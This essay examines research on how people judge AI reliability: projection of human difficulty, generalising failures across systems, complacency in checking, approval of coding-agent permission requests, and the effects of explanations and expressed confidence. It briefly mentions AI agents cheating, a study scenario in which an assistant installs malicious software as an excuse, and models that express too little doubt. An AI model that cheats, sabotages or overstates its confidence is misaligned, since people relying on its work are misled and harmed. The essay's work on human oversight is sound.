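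New participants then predicted which problems would be answered correctly, 222 of them for a randomly chosen person and 911 for ChatGPT. The second group gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance on the problems people find easiest and 65% on the hardest. They overestimated it on the easy problems and underestimated it on the hard ones. Their predictions fell with difficulty about half as steeply as predictions about a person did. This could mean that they only partly projected human difficulty onto ChatGPT, or that they thought machines were better at mathematics in general. Dreyfuss and Raux found some support for the second explanation.

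Participants next saw one of ChatGPT's results on another problem and could revise a prediction. A failure lowered their predictions modestly more if the problem was easy for people. In the researchers' regression, failing a problem that 9% of people get wrong lowered predictions about five points more than failing one that 77% get wrong. Difficulty mattered more after successes, when solving a very hard problem raised predictions about 13 points more than solving a very easy one. People who judge ChatGPT by what humans find difficult can therefore overtrust it as easily as they undertrust it.

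ChatGPT 3.5 is now several generations old, and we can infer little about current systems from its mistakes in school mathematics. The finding is about the people, who judged what the model could do by how hard the problems are for humans, even though that didn't predict its mistakes. The same habit would mislead them about any system whose difficulties differ from ours. Some of the best models of 2026, for example, still occasionally miscount mugs, a task people find easy.

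### All or nothing

Someone who thinks a system has one general level of ability has little reason to use it for some tasks and not others. If it beats people on hard problems, they would conclude that it is more able than people and expect it to do better on easy problems too. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that in their model, a firm that fully projects ends up using AI for both of two kinds of task or for neither, even when using it for only one would be best.

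Researchers tested a version of this with two kinds of school problems, marked blue and green. People solved 78% of the easy blue problems and 23% of the hard green ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. Participants assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to a person or the AI and saw whether their choice succeeded. They then chose who would do ten more problems of each kind.

For 59 participants, the AI was named Morgan and had a human-like logo and a typewriter effect when it answered. For another 58, the researchers called it a "black box" and avoided describing it in human terms. In the Morgan group, 34% chose the AI for everything, compared with 15% in the black-box group. The best choice was to use the AI only for the hard problems, and 55% of the Morgan group and 73% of the black-box group did so.

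The samples were small, and the finding that people chose better when the AI was a black box is the less certain of the two. In an earlier round with about 150 people in each group, the black-box group was again less likely to choose the AI for everything, but no more likely to make the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school" in the second round because they think many participants in the earlier one had misjudged which problems were hard for people. The black-box description also lowered participants' initial expectations of the AI, though this explained only part of its effect.

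Choosing the AI for everything was a small mistake. It would get about 13.2 of the 20 final problems right, compared with 14.4 for the best choice and only 10.1 for rejecting the AI altogether. In this setting, a person who gave up on the AI after seeing it fail an easy problem would lose more than three times as many correct answers as one who trusted it with everything. Trusting it too much could easily be the worse mistake on tasks where a wrong answer does harm.

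### Absurd answers from a useful chatbot

Projection may also explain why absurd mistakes put people off. Dreyfuss and Raux ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions on the website ParentData.org. Dewey is highly accurate overall but sometimes misunderstands a question. Someone who asks which car seat to buy might get advice on where to install one, or on brands of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person would be more likely to make the first mistake.

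The researchers collected pairs of real conversations in which users had asked the same question in different words and got answers that parents rated equally useless. One answer in each pair was a more reasonable misunderstanding than the other. They showed the reasonable failures to 451 parents or expectant parents and the unreasonable ones to 454 others. Both groups lost trust in Dewey, but the second group's trust fell 75% more. Participants could then choose between a link to Dewey and a link to parenting articles. Of those who had seen reasonable mistakes, 49% chose Dewey, compared with 39% of those who had seen unreasonable ones. Few people went on to use it, but the rate was still higher in the first group, at 3.3% against 1.3%.

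It is less clear that the second group was wrong. A bizarre mistake is useful evidence that the system does not work as a person does, and Rathkopf and Heinrichs worry about strange errors because users can't anticipate them. But a parent who asks about car seats and reads about baby food will notice at once and lose only a few seconds. Plausible but wrong advice about installing the seat could do much more harm. People who trust a system more after plausible mistakes may therefore be favouring the kind of mistake they are least likely to catch.

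### Seeing a pattern of failures

A later experiment found less evidence of projection in people's behaviour. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success.

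More failures led to lower bids, from an average of 27 cents after one failure to 21 cents after five. But bids averaged 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, which was not a significant difference. One survey measure, of how much participants expected AI to help them, did fall more after failures on easy diagrams. The effect on expectations may therefore be real but too small to change what people will pay.

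The bids also changed surprisingly little with the tool's record. A risk-neutral bidder who expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration would bid up to 45 cents after one failure in ten and 25 cents after five. The actual bids fell by 6 cents instead of 20, and bids for the tool with the best record were much lower than its record justified. Participants had reasons to be cautious, since they had to write the instructions for the new diagrams themselves and may have disliked gambling. Still, they seem to have underreacted to a run of results, as did the participants in Biswas and colleagues' study.

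The difference from the mathematics experiment may come from how much people saw. After one failure on an easy problem, a person has to guess what else the system will get wrong, and the obvious guide is how hard a problem is for humans. People who have seen ten diagrams in order of difficulty know which ones the system gets wrong. Anthis and colleagues similarly suggest that people may accept an unfamiliar pattern of errors if it is clear enough. For example, people still trust calculators to do arithmetic, at which they are superhuman, even though they can't hold a conversation.

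Users of a general assistant rarely see such a clear pattern. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes how a model may answer one request correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to another that looks similar. When failures are this local, one failure is weak evidence of how the model will handle even a similar request, and a user who generalises from it may misjudge which other requests will fail.

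### From grammar to travel plans

People also carry expectations between tasks that have little in common. Biswas and colleagues built an assistant that was right on 30% of grammar problems, 60% of travel plans and 90% of questions about pictures, and participants met these tasks in different orders. If one participant's estimate of the assistant's accuracy was 10 points higher than another's at the end of a task, it was about 3 points higher at the start of the next. So if one person's estimate had fallen to 30% after the grammar problems and another's had risen to 90% after the pictures, they would start the travel plans about 18 points apart, even though the assistant would be equally accurate for both.

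Biswas and colleagues consider this irrational because they think a rational user would start afresh with each task. That seems too strict. The participants knew they were using one assistant, and they could not have known that its accuracy on each task was unrelated to its accuracy on the others. A company that builds a poor grammar checker may also build a poor travel planner. Carrying over three points in ten is a mistake only if the abilities are less closely related than that, and for most systems nobody has told the user how closely they are related.

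People do at least distinguish between subjects. According to Dreyfuss and Raux's summary, Vafa and colleagues (2024) found that people use a language model's performance in mathematics to judge its ability in physics, but not in literature. This inference is sensible for human students, whose marks in mathematics and physics tend to go together. Vafa and colleagues also found that these predictions could be inaccurate for language models, especially larger ones.

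### From one system to all of them

A failure can also damage trust in systems that had nothing to do with it. Human-factors researchers call it *system-wide trust* when people trust or distrust several automated aids as a unit, and *component-specific trust* when they judge each aid on its own record. With modern AI products, people may treat everything called "AI" as a single unit.

Longoni and colleagues examined this in 13 studies with 3,724 participants. In one, participants read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care allowance had dropped from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision and half that a person had. They then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how likely it was that another algorithm, or another person, would miscalculate benefits in Kentucky. The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. The researchers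 call this greater tendency to generalise from an algorithm's failure *algorithmic transference*.

They found the effect repeatedly, with sizes mostly between 0.34 and 0.65 standard deviations. This means that a randomly chosen participant from the algorithm group would give a higher rating than one from the human group about 60% of the time at the lower end of that range and about 68% at the upper end. Technology workers showed the effect too, and people who scored well on a test of knowledge about AI were no less prone to it. It also affected what people said they would do. In one comparison, parents read that either an algorithm or a person in Michigan had got most of the benefit calculations wrong. They then said how willing they would be to apply for the same benefits in another state that also used an algorithm or a person, respectively. Those who had read about the algorithm were less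 willing to apply.

Longoni and colleagues think people generalise one algorithm's failure to others because they see algorithms as all alike. People tend to see more variety within their own group than in others, and participants placed algorithms firmly outside their own group. They also rated algorithms that do the same job as more similar to one another (5.60 out of 7) than people who do it (4.46), and this difference statistically accounted for most of the generalisation.

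To test the explanation more directly, the researchers told some participants in a further experiment that different states hired different contractors, so their algorithms had little in common. The gap between algorithms and people nearly vanished. With this information, the average ratings were 4.64 for algorithms and 4.45 for people, compared with 5.28 and 4.39 without it. The information should not have mattered if participants had simply disliked algorithms or held them to higher standards. Transference also disappeared when the second algorithm only assisted a person who made the final decision.

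Other experiments support the general finding, but researchers disagree about the cause. In *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) report four experiments in which people generalised more widely from an AI system's error than from a comparable human one. They attribute this to a belief that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its errors. That belief explains why people would expect the same system to fail again, but to expect a different system to fail, they must also think the two are alike, so both explanations may apply. According to Biswas and colleagues, *One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) found that people were less willing to use unrelated algorithms after one performed badly.

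People sometimes generalise from one person's failure as readily as from one machine's. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) had participants read about an assistant that deliberately installed malicious software at work as an excuse for falling behind. In the first experiment, this lowered participants' moral opinion of assistants in general by similar amounts whether the assistant was a chatbot or a person. In the second, the assistant was named Ezal, and participants rated AIs and humans in general. Ezal's misconduct lowered their opinion of AIs when Ezal was an AI, but did not lower their opinion of humans when Ezal was human. This may be because people see personal assistants as about as uniform a group as chatbots, but see humanity as more varied. The study measured moral judgments, so its findings may not apply to ordinary mistakes.

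### When is another system's failure evidence?

Participants in these studies may have reasoned well from a doubtful belief. If algorithms really are more alike than people, then a failure by one should lower our expectations of the others by more. The example of the 2% and 20% failure rates shows how much depends on this. Suppose a user is considering two new systems, each equally likely to have either rate, and sees the first one fail. The failure rate they should expect from the second depends on how the two are related:

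| Relation between the two failure rates | Expected failure rate of the second system |
|---|---|
| Always the same | 18.4% |
| An even chance of being the same, otherwise unrelated | 14.7% |
| Unrelated | 11.0% |

If the two systems always have the same failure rate, a failure by the first is as much evidence about the second as a failure by the second would have been. If their rates are unrelated, the second's expected failure rate stays at 11%.

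Longoni and colleagues argue that government algorithms are unlikely to resemble one another, because agencies hire different contractors or develop the algorithms themselves. Gray Swan found that AI agents also differ widely in how often they cheat, so someone who catches one of the worst models cheating learns little about how often the best one does.

But many AI products are more closely related than their names suggest. Companies often build them by adapting the same base model, and a defect in that model can pass to every product built on it. Even models from different developers may make similar mistakes. The blog post *We're All Wrong in the Same Places* reports a comparison of more than 350 models. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The best models gave the same wrong answers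 more often than the weaker ones did.

This is evidence that models share particular errors, which is different from sharing an overall failure rate. Suppose two models both fail on the same 5% of questions. If one gave a wrong answer, the user should expect the other to get that question wrong too, but would have no reason to trust it less on other questions. The evidence is therefore a reason to be cautious about asking a second model to check the first one's answer. It is a much weaker reason to decide, after seeing a chatbot invent a quotation, that no AI system can be trusted to read a scan.

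Users seldom have the facts they need to judge how far a failure generalises. Participants generalised less widely once the researchers told them that the algorithms came from different contractors, so people can use such information when they have it. But a company could make the same claim, true or not, to distance its product from a competitor's failure. Without reliable information, people can also generalise too little. A law firm whose research tool misstates a rule might switch to a rival product built on the same model and get the same misstatement again.

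## Why do people stop checking a system that usually works?

Checking an AI system takes effort, and when the system usually works, checking usually finds nothing, so people check less. They then see fewer of the mistakes that would give them a reason to check more, because they have to look for any mistake that isn't obvious. Even so, people who keep using a system are better placed to learn about it than people who give up on it.

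### Fewer checks, fewer visible mistakes

In the earlier examples, a check takes one minute and a missed mistake wastes ten. Someone who checks every answer from an assistant with a 2% failure rate would be right to stop, because they spend about 50 minutes on checks to catch one mistake, which saves them only ten.

Now suppose the provider changes the model and the failure rate rises to 15%, above the 10% at which checking starts to save time. How soon the user discovers this depends on how much they still check:

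| Share of answers checked | Mistakes found in the next 100 answers, on average | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|
| All | 15 | Almost zero |
| 1 in 10 | 1.5 | 20% |
| 1 in 50 | 0.3 | 72% |

A user who checks one answer in 50 will probably find nothing wrong, and may take this as a reason to check even less. They mistakenly value a check only for the error it might catch. A check also helps them judge how reliable later answers will be, which is useful even when the failure rate is low, because the rate can change without notice.

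Users can also overestimate how much evidence they have. Someone who has received 1,000 answers, checked 100 and found no mistakes can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3%. If they count the 900 unchecked answers as successes too, they will put the limit at 0.3%.

Some failures are obvious without checking, such as a program that won't run, but others cause trouble because nobody notices them. Tan and colleagues describe automation that becomes less reliable without any direct sign, so operators have to infer the change from a few scattered errors while doing their work.

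The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work or if they had a more favourable attitude to AI.

### Complacency before AI

Human-factors researchers studied this problem long before people had AI assistants. They distinguish automation bias, which is about following automated advice, from *complacency*, which is about monitoring. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, most definitions of complacency have three parts: a person monitors an automated system, they do so less often than they should, and performance suffers as a result. Someone who stops checking an assistant with a 2% failure rate is therefore complacent only if a sensible person would have checked more.

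Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the classic account of the problem, cites research from 1950 showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where very little happens. Designers automate a process to replace human control and problem solving, but they still need someone to supervise the automation and deal with abnormal conditions. Bainbridge argues that this person needs more skill than before, in a passage quoted in the 2020 blog post *Ironies of automation*. Operators learn a process by running it and seeing the results, and automation takes away much of that practice.

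In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the first experimental evidence of how complacency affects performance. They compared automation whose reliability stayed constant with automation whose reliability varied. After about 20 minutes, operators were substantially worse at detecting failures when reliability was constant. They may have settled on a level of trust and stopped testing it, while changes in the other system's reliability gave operators a reason to keep checking.

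When monitoring was the operators' only task, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. So boredom can't be the whole explanation, at least over sessions of that length. People seem to move their attention away from automation when they have other tasks to do. A programmer who has to approve an AI agent's actions while working on a project is in a similar position.

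People can get worse at monitoring a system as it becomes more reliable. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the work by hand. Making a system more reliable may therefore help less than its developers expect. For example, if a system fails 100 times and its user catches 60 of the failures, 40 get through. The same number get through if a better version fails 50 times and the user catches 10.

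The most reliable systems fail once in 10 million hours of use, so most of their operators will never see a failure. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reports that these operators tend to underestimate the possibility of an error.

### Approving an agent's requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) provides some of the best recent data on this question. Until then, Claude Code normally asked users for permission before taking an action, such as running a command. Users approved 97% of these requests, but they rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval.

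The 97% figure alone does not show that users were careless. If 99% of the requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would have approved 99%. Users do reject some of the agent's plans, but they may do so because they prefer another approach rather than because they found a mistake.

Anthropic tested whether people notice dangerous permission requests by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

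Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these two figures compare different people. Those who reached 50 requests may have included more people who clicked through quickly from the start. Even if fatigue or habit explains the whole fall, the fall was only 12 points. Testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands early on, so most of the failure came before any long run of harmless requests in the session. They may have already been in the habit of approving requests, or they may not have recognised the danger.

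The setting could have affected the result in either direction. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a bad command. But they knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which might have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic was also justifying its decision to replace most of these requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

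Anthropic found that 62% of users had already turned off permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests turned off. Someone who does this gives up a chance to catch a dangerous command, but if they were approving everything anyway, they lose very little protection.

### Better supervision or less care?

Anthropic's earlier usage study, from February 2026, gives a more favourable picture of experienced users. The share of sessions in which users let Claude Code run without approving its actions rose from about 20% among new users to over 40% by 750 sessions. But Anthropic also found that users interrupted the agent more as they gained experience, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is a stretch of work between one message from the user and the agent's next stop.)

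Anthropic interprets this as a change in how experienced users supervise. They let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting, which may be a better use of their attention than approving every command. This is plausible for software, because programmers can run the code to see whether it works. Among Anthropic's own staff, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Intervening less often was reasonable if the agent needed less help.

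The same figures are also compatible with users taking less care. Once users turn off approval requests, they can no longer stop the agent by refusing one and must interrupt it instead. Interruptions could therefore rise even if users stopped the agent less often overall. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical than Anthropic, reporting that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

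Users often interrupted the agent for reasons other than catching mistakes. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% when the user had enough help to carry on alone. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they give the agent harder tasks. People who found the agent unhelpful may have left before reaching 750 sessions.

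An interruption rate can't show how well someone supervises, because it doesn't show whether they interrupt at the right time. Suppose two users each complete 1,000 turns and interrupt 90 of them, so both appear in Anthropic's data with a rate of 9%. For each user, the agent makes a serious mistake in 50 turns. The first user stops 40 of these mistakes, while the second stops five, about as many as they would by interrupting at random.

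To tell the two readings apart, researchers would need to know how often users step in when the agent is going wrong and how often they step in when it isn't. They could plant harmless mistakes at random points in volunteers' own projects and follow the same people for several months, keeping the tasks similar in difficulty. They could also trace later defects back to the sessions that produced them. If experienced users caught as many mistakes as before with fewer approvals, their supervision would have become more efficient. If they interrupted more but caught fewer mistakes, Anthropic's favourable reading would be wrong.

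The August experiment shows that people are bad at catching a dangerous command in a stream of requests, which supports Anthropic's argument that approving every action gives little protection. It gives no evidence on whether people who stop approving actions then watch the agent carefully.

### Doctors with faulty advice

Doctors have more reason than paid testers to care about a wrong answer, and more knowledge to help them recognise one. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 that tested whether this protects them from bad advice. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious cases, with conventional reference material and optional advice from ChatGPT-4o.

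For 22 of the doctors, the advice was free of errors. For the other 22, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Three doctors who did not know which group each participant was in then scored the answers:

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
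|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These averages include the three cases with good advice. If the second group did as well on those three as the first group did overall, its doctors chose the right diagnosis in only about 62% of the cases with planted errors.

The researchers attribute the difference to automation bias, but their design can't show that it was the only cause. The comparison group had correct advice, which probably helped. A doctor who recognised and ignored a planted error would have lacked that help, and might have scored lower for that reason alone. A third group with no AI advice would have shown how much the false advice misled people. Half of the cases also contained planted errors, so the trial shows how doctors respond to bad advice, but not how their checking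 changes after a system has been reliable for a long time.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they said was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so expertise helped, but even they were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. All the radiologists saw the ten correct suggestions first, so we can't tell how much that good start contributed.

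Studies in which the system made fewer errors, or more natural ones, have found less harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists worked with a model that made errors the researchers had not planted. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. The researchers judged that a pathologist had given up a correct diagnosis by adopting the model's error in 12 of the 5,264. In 477 readings, a pathologist who had been wrong without the model was right with it. The model may have made its mistakes on cases that pathologists also found difficult, which would have left fewer correct diagnoses to lose.

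*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) also found that experts rarely gave up a correct judgment for the AI's wrong one. They did so in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, and time pressure did not make this more frequent. But the 560 include assessments where the AI was right, so the rate when it was wrong must have been higher. The experts switched from a wrong judgment to a right one only 29 times, so in this study changing their minds introduced more errors than it corrected.

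### When people see the result but don't change their minds

Checking helps people calibrate trust only if they learn from what they find. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) examined this by returning to their experiment with grammar, travel and picture questions. Participants had seen the correct answer after every problem, so they couldn't miss a mistake by failing to check.

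Participants left their estimate of the assistant's accuracy unchanged after 67.3% of the 7,200 results. The earlier finding that they adjusted their estimates only about half as much as they should have (a slope of 0.494) therefore combines many unchanged estimates with fewer that changed. Among the estimates that changed, the slope was 0.949, close to the adjustment the evidence justified. Excluding the unchanged estimates would tend to raise the slope whatever the reason they hadn't changed, so this figure doesn't show that participants reasoned almost perfectly when they did change their estimates.

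Participants were most likely to change their reports when the result was far from what they expected. When they did, their reports moved by roughly a fifth of that distance. For someone who gives the assistant a 90% chance of success, a success is 10 points away and a failure is 90 points away, so the report would rise by about two points or fall by about 17. Participants with higher expectations were also less likely to change their reports, after adjusting for how surprising the result was.

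People can report the same estimate even when their belief has changed slightly. If someone's 90% estimate carries as much weight as nine past results, one more success should raise it by just one point, and many people wouldn't bother to move a slider by so little. Biswas and colleagues accept that rounding or tiredness could explain some of the unchanged reports.

But rounding seems unlikely to explain everything. Participants who never changed their reports in any of the 30 problems started with an average error of 29.5 points from the assistant's true accuracy, close to the others' 30.5. By the end of a task, the others had reduced their error to 21.1 points, while the first group's was still 29.5, although both groups saw equally surprising results. Neither knowledge of AI nor a general tendency to trust automation predicted who would never change their reports.

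### Overtrust and overreaction in the same person

The same person can trust AI too much at one time and too little at another, without any change in temperament. A user might check an assistant's first 20 answers, find them all correct and stop checking. If the assistant's failure rate is 4%, there is a 44% chance that all 20 will be correct. Over the next 480 answers, the assistant makes about 19 mistakes, but the user notices none of them and comes to think of it as almost perfect. Then a customer complains about a wrong answer, and the user goes back to doing everything by hand.

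The assistant was equally reliable throughout. At the costs assumed earlier, using it without checking was still a good choice on average. The user's overconfidence before the complaint helped make them too suspicious afterwards, because one mistake looks much worse after a record that seemed perfect.

*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* describes how people often rely on flawed automation to save mental effort for other tasks. They also tend to underestimate how reliable imperfect automation is, possibly because they expect it to be perfect and give its errors too much weight. Someone who expects automation to be perfect has no reason to check it until they see a mistake, and then they can't make sense of the mistake.

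Some loss of trust after the complaint is justified. The user has learned that they can miss wrong answers, so their record consists of the 20 answers they checked, not all 500. Checking a sample of the others would be sensible, because it would show whether such mistakes are few or many.

People can also trust one part of a system too much and another too little. A lawyer who once caught an AI assistant inventing a citation may look up every citation from then on and never check its summaries of the cases. This is reasonable if citations are the main weakness. But if the summaries are wrong just as often, the lawyer won't find out, because they check only where they have already found a mistake.

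In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) found that a group of 46 doctors sometimes rejected correct AI advice and sometimes accepted wrong advice. Each doctor answered 16 questions about skin conditions, first alone and then with advice from an AI system. In 171 cases the doctor was wrong and the AI was right, and the doctor failed to adopt its answer in 61 of them (36%). In 48 cases the doctor was right and the AI was wrong, and the doctor gave up the correct answer in 17 (35%). These are totals for the group, so some doctors may have been mostly too trusting and others mostly too wary. Overall, the advice raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. If all the doctors had trusted the AI less, they might have kept some of the 17 correct answers they gave up, but they would probably also have missed some of the 110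 corrections they made by taking its advice.

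## Do explanations, confidence scores and warnings help users trust correctly?

The doctors who judged skin conditions with AI advice needed to doubt the advice when it was wrong and accept it when it was right. Developers try to help users do this by showing explanations, confidence scores or warnings. But these can also raise or lower trust in every answer, whether it is right or wrong.

Many studies can't distinguish better-calibrated trust from higher trust. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) surveyed 96 papers on calibrating trust. It excluded studies that only compared trust with and without an explanation, because a rise in trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it. None of the 96 papers reported a field study, so the evidence comes from laboratories and online panels.

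### Explanations that persuade

By 2020, many experiments had found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI in these experiments was more accurate than the people it advised. In one experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. Because the AI was more accurate, any explanation that made people follow it more often would have raised their scores.

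Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks that people and the AI did about equally well. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from the American law school admission test. Everyone with AI help saw the AI's answer and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which for reviews highlighted the words that most influenced the AI.

On the beer reviews, people working alone were 82% accurate and the AI was 84% accurate. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were 89% accurate. Those who also saw an explanation were 88% accurate, not a significant difference. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explanations tended to help when the AI was right but made people less accurate when it was wrong.

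Overall accuracy can hide much of this harm. The AI was right about 42 of the 50 beer reviews. If explanations raise accuracy on those 42 by one percentage point, accuracy on the other eight can fall by five points without lowering the total. The book reviews were an exception: explanations made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most participants could see these mistakes and learned to rely on the AI less.

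### Explanations that make checking easier

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) think that earlier explanations failed because using them took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, studying an AI's reasons for its answer to a comprehension question can take about as much effort as reading the passage.

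The experiment to test this used mazes with four possible exits. The AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route as a highlighted line, which went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. They could check the suggestion by following the line instead of solving the maze.

In small and medium mazes, the line showing the route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), people who saw the line accepted fewer wrong exits. Other participants got the same route as a list of directions, such as "left" and "up", which was much harder to follow, and they accepted wrong exits about as often as people who got no explanation. In a further test, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants who saw this accepted a wrong exit. People also accepted fewer wrong exits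 when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent, so they seem to have weighed the effort of checking against the benefit.

The same reasoning applies to the 95% assistant, whose user sensibly checked nothing and lost about 500 minutes over a thousand answers. If an explanation cut each check from one minute to 15 seconds, checking everything would take 250 minutes and catch every mistake. The user would then do better to check every answer, even while trusting the assistant as much as before.

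Mazes are an unusually favourable case, however, because a route that stays between the walls proves that the exit is right, however the AI found it. A highlighted patch on a medical scan shows what influenced a diagnosis but does not prove that the diagnosis is right. In the maze, software that can turn the line blue can also detect the wall, so it could reject the answer without a person checking it. Explanations are more useful when people can recognise mistakes that software can't. For instance, if an assistant quotes the clause behind a legal claim, a lawyer can judge whether the clause supports it, though another clause might still override it.

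### Should developers stop explaining answers?

Some researchers think an explanation can raise trust merely by being present, because people take it as a sign that the system is competent. In the maze experiments, people accepted no more wrong exits with written directions than with no explanation, which is some evidence against this. But explanations can do harm in other ways. Wischnewski and colleagues describe a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people who got more information about a model became worse at noticing and correcting its mistakes, possibly because they had too much to take in.

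Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) make a more basic objection in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*. Developers often explain an opaque model by building a simpler one that approximates it. If the simpler model matched the original exactly, the original would no longer be opaque. If it doesn't match, the explanation may misdescribe how the original reached its answer. Afroogh and colleagues accept that explanation tools are useful to developers looking for bugs, but they think researchers should concentrate on having experts verify AI outputs and on models that people can understand directly.

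Defenders can reply that an approximation may still help, as a simplified map helps a visitor who doesn't need every street. This only partly answers the objection, because the map is less useful if the visitor can't tell which parts are wrong. A better reply is that some explanations support an answer without describing how anyone reached it. The bookkeeper's invoices are one example, and the line through the maze is another, which helped people because they could check it. Whether a model's account of its own reasoning is true is a separate question. The two sides therefore disagree less than they appear to, because an explanation of this kind is a way to verify the output.

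*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which explanations did not significantly change how well people and AI performed together. This average could include both helpful and harmful explanations, so it is a reason to test each one on cases where the AI is wrong rather than to abandon them all.

### How sure does the system sound?

A language model calculates probabilities for the possible answers to a multiple-choice question. Researchers can sometimes read these probabilities, but users normally see only the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked how much of the model's information about its own accuracy reaches users. Across their two main experiments, 301 people read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the chance that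 each answer was correct.

People tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. Their judgments also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' own probabilities did. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

Some of the overestimate may come from the choice of questions. The researchers picked questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. A participant who expected the models' usual performance would have overestimated their accuracy on these questions. But the choice of questions does not explain the effect of explanation length, which the researchers varied separately.

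Steyvers and colleagues then began the explanations with words expressing low, medium or high confidence. When these words matched the model's internal probability, people estimated its accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models they tested are now old, but users still can't see a newer model's probability unless the developer puts it into words or numbers.

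The choice of words can matter a great deal. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer that began with each of many phrases, including these:

| Opening words | How often people relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% |
| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
| I'm fairly sure it's | 68% |
| I'm pretty confident it's | 84% |
| I am certain it's | 96% |

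People clearly notice expressions of doubt, but phrases with nearly the same meaning had quite different effects. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because every figure is a multiple of 4%, which suggests only about 25 responses for each phrase.

Expressions of doubt help only if they accompany the wrong answers. If the 95% assistant expressed doubt about exactly the 103 rare requests, a user who checked only those would lose about 190 minutes instead of 500. But if it expressed doubt about 103 requests at random, the user would find only about five mistakes and miss the other 45. The user would lose about 550 minutes to checks and missed mistakes, which is more than if they had ignored the doubts.

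According to *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), which summarises several studies, language models express doubt too rarely. Ulmer and colleagues found that models express less doubt in order to sound helpful and decisive. In a 2023 study by Harsha and colleagues, models reported 94% confidence on average, whether their explanations were good or bad. Jackson and colleagues found that models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was severe or the user sounded anxious, which is when users may most need them.

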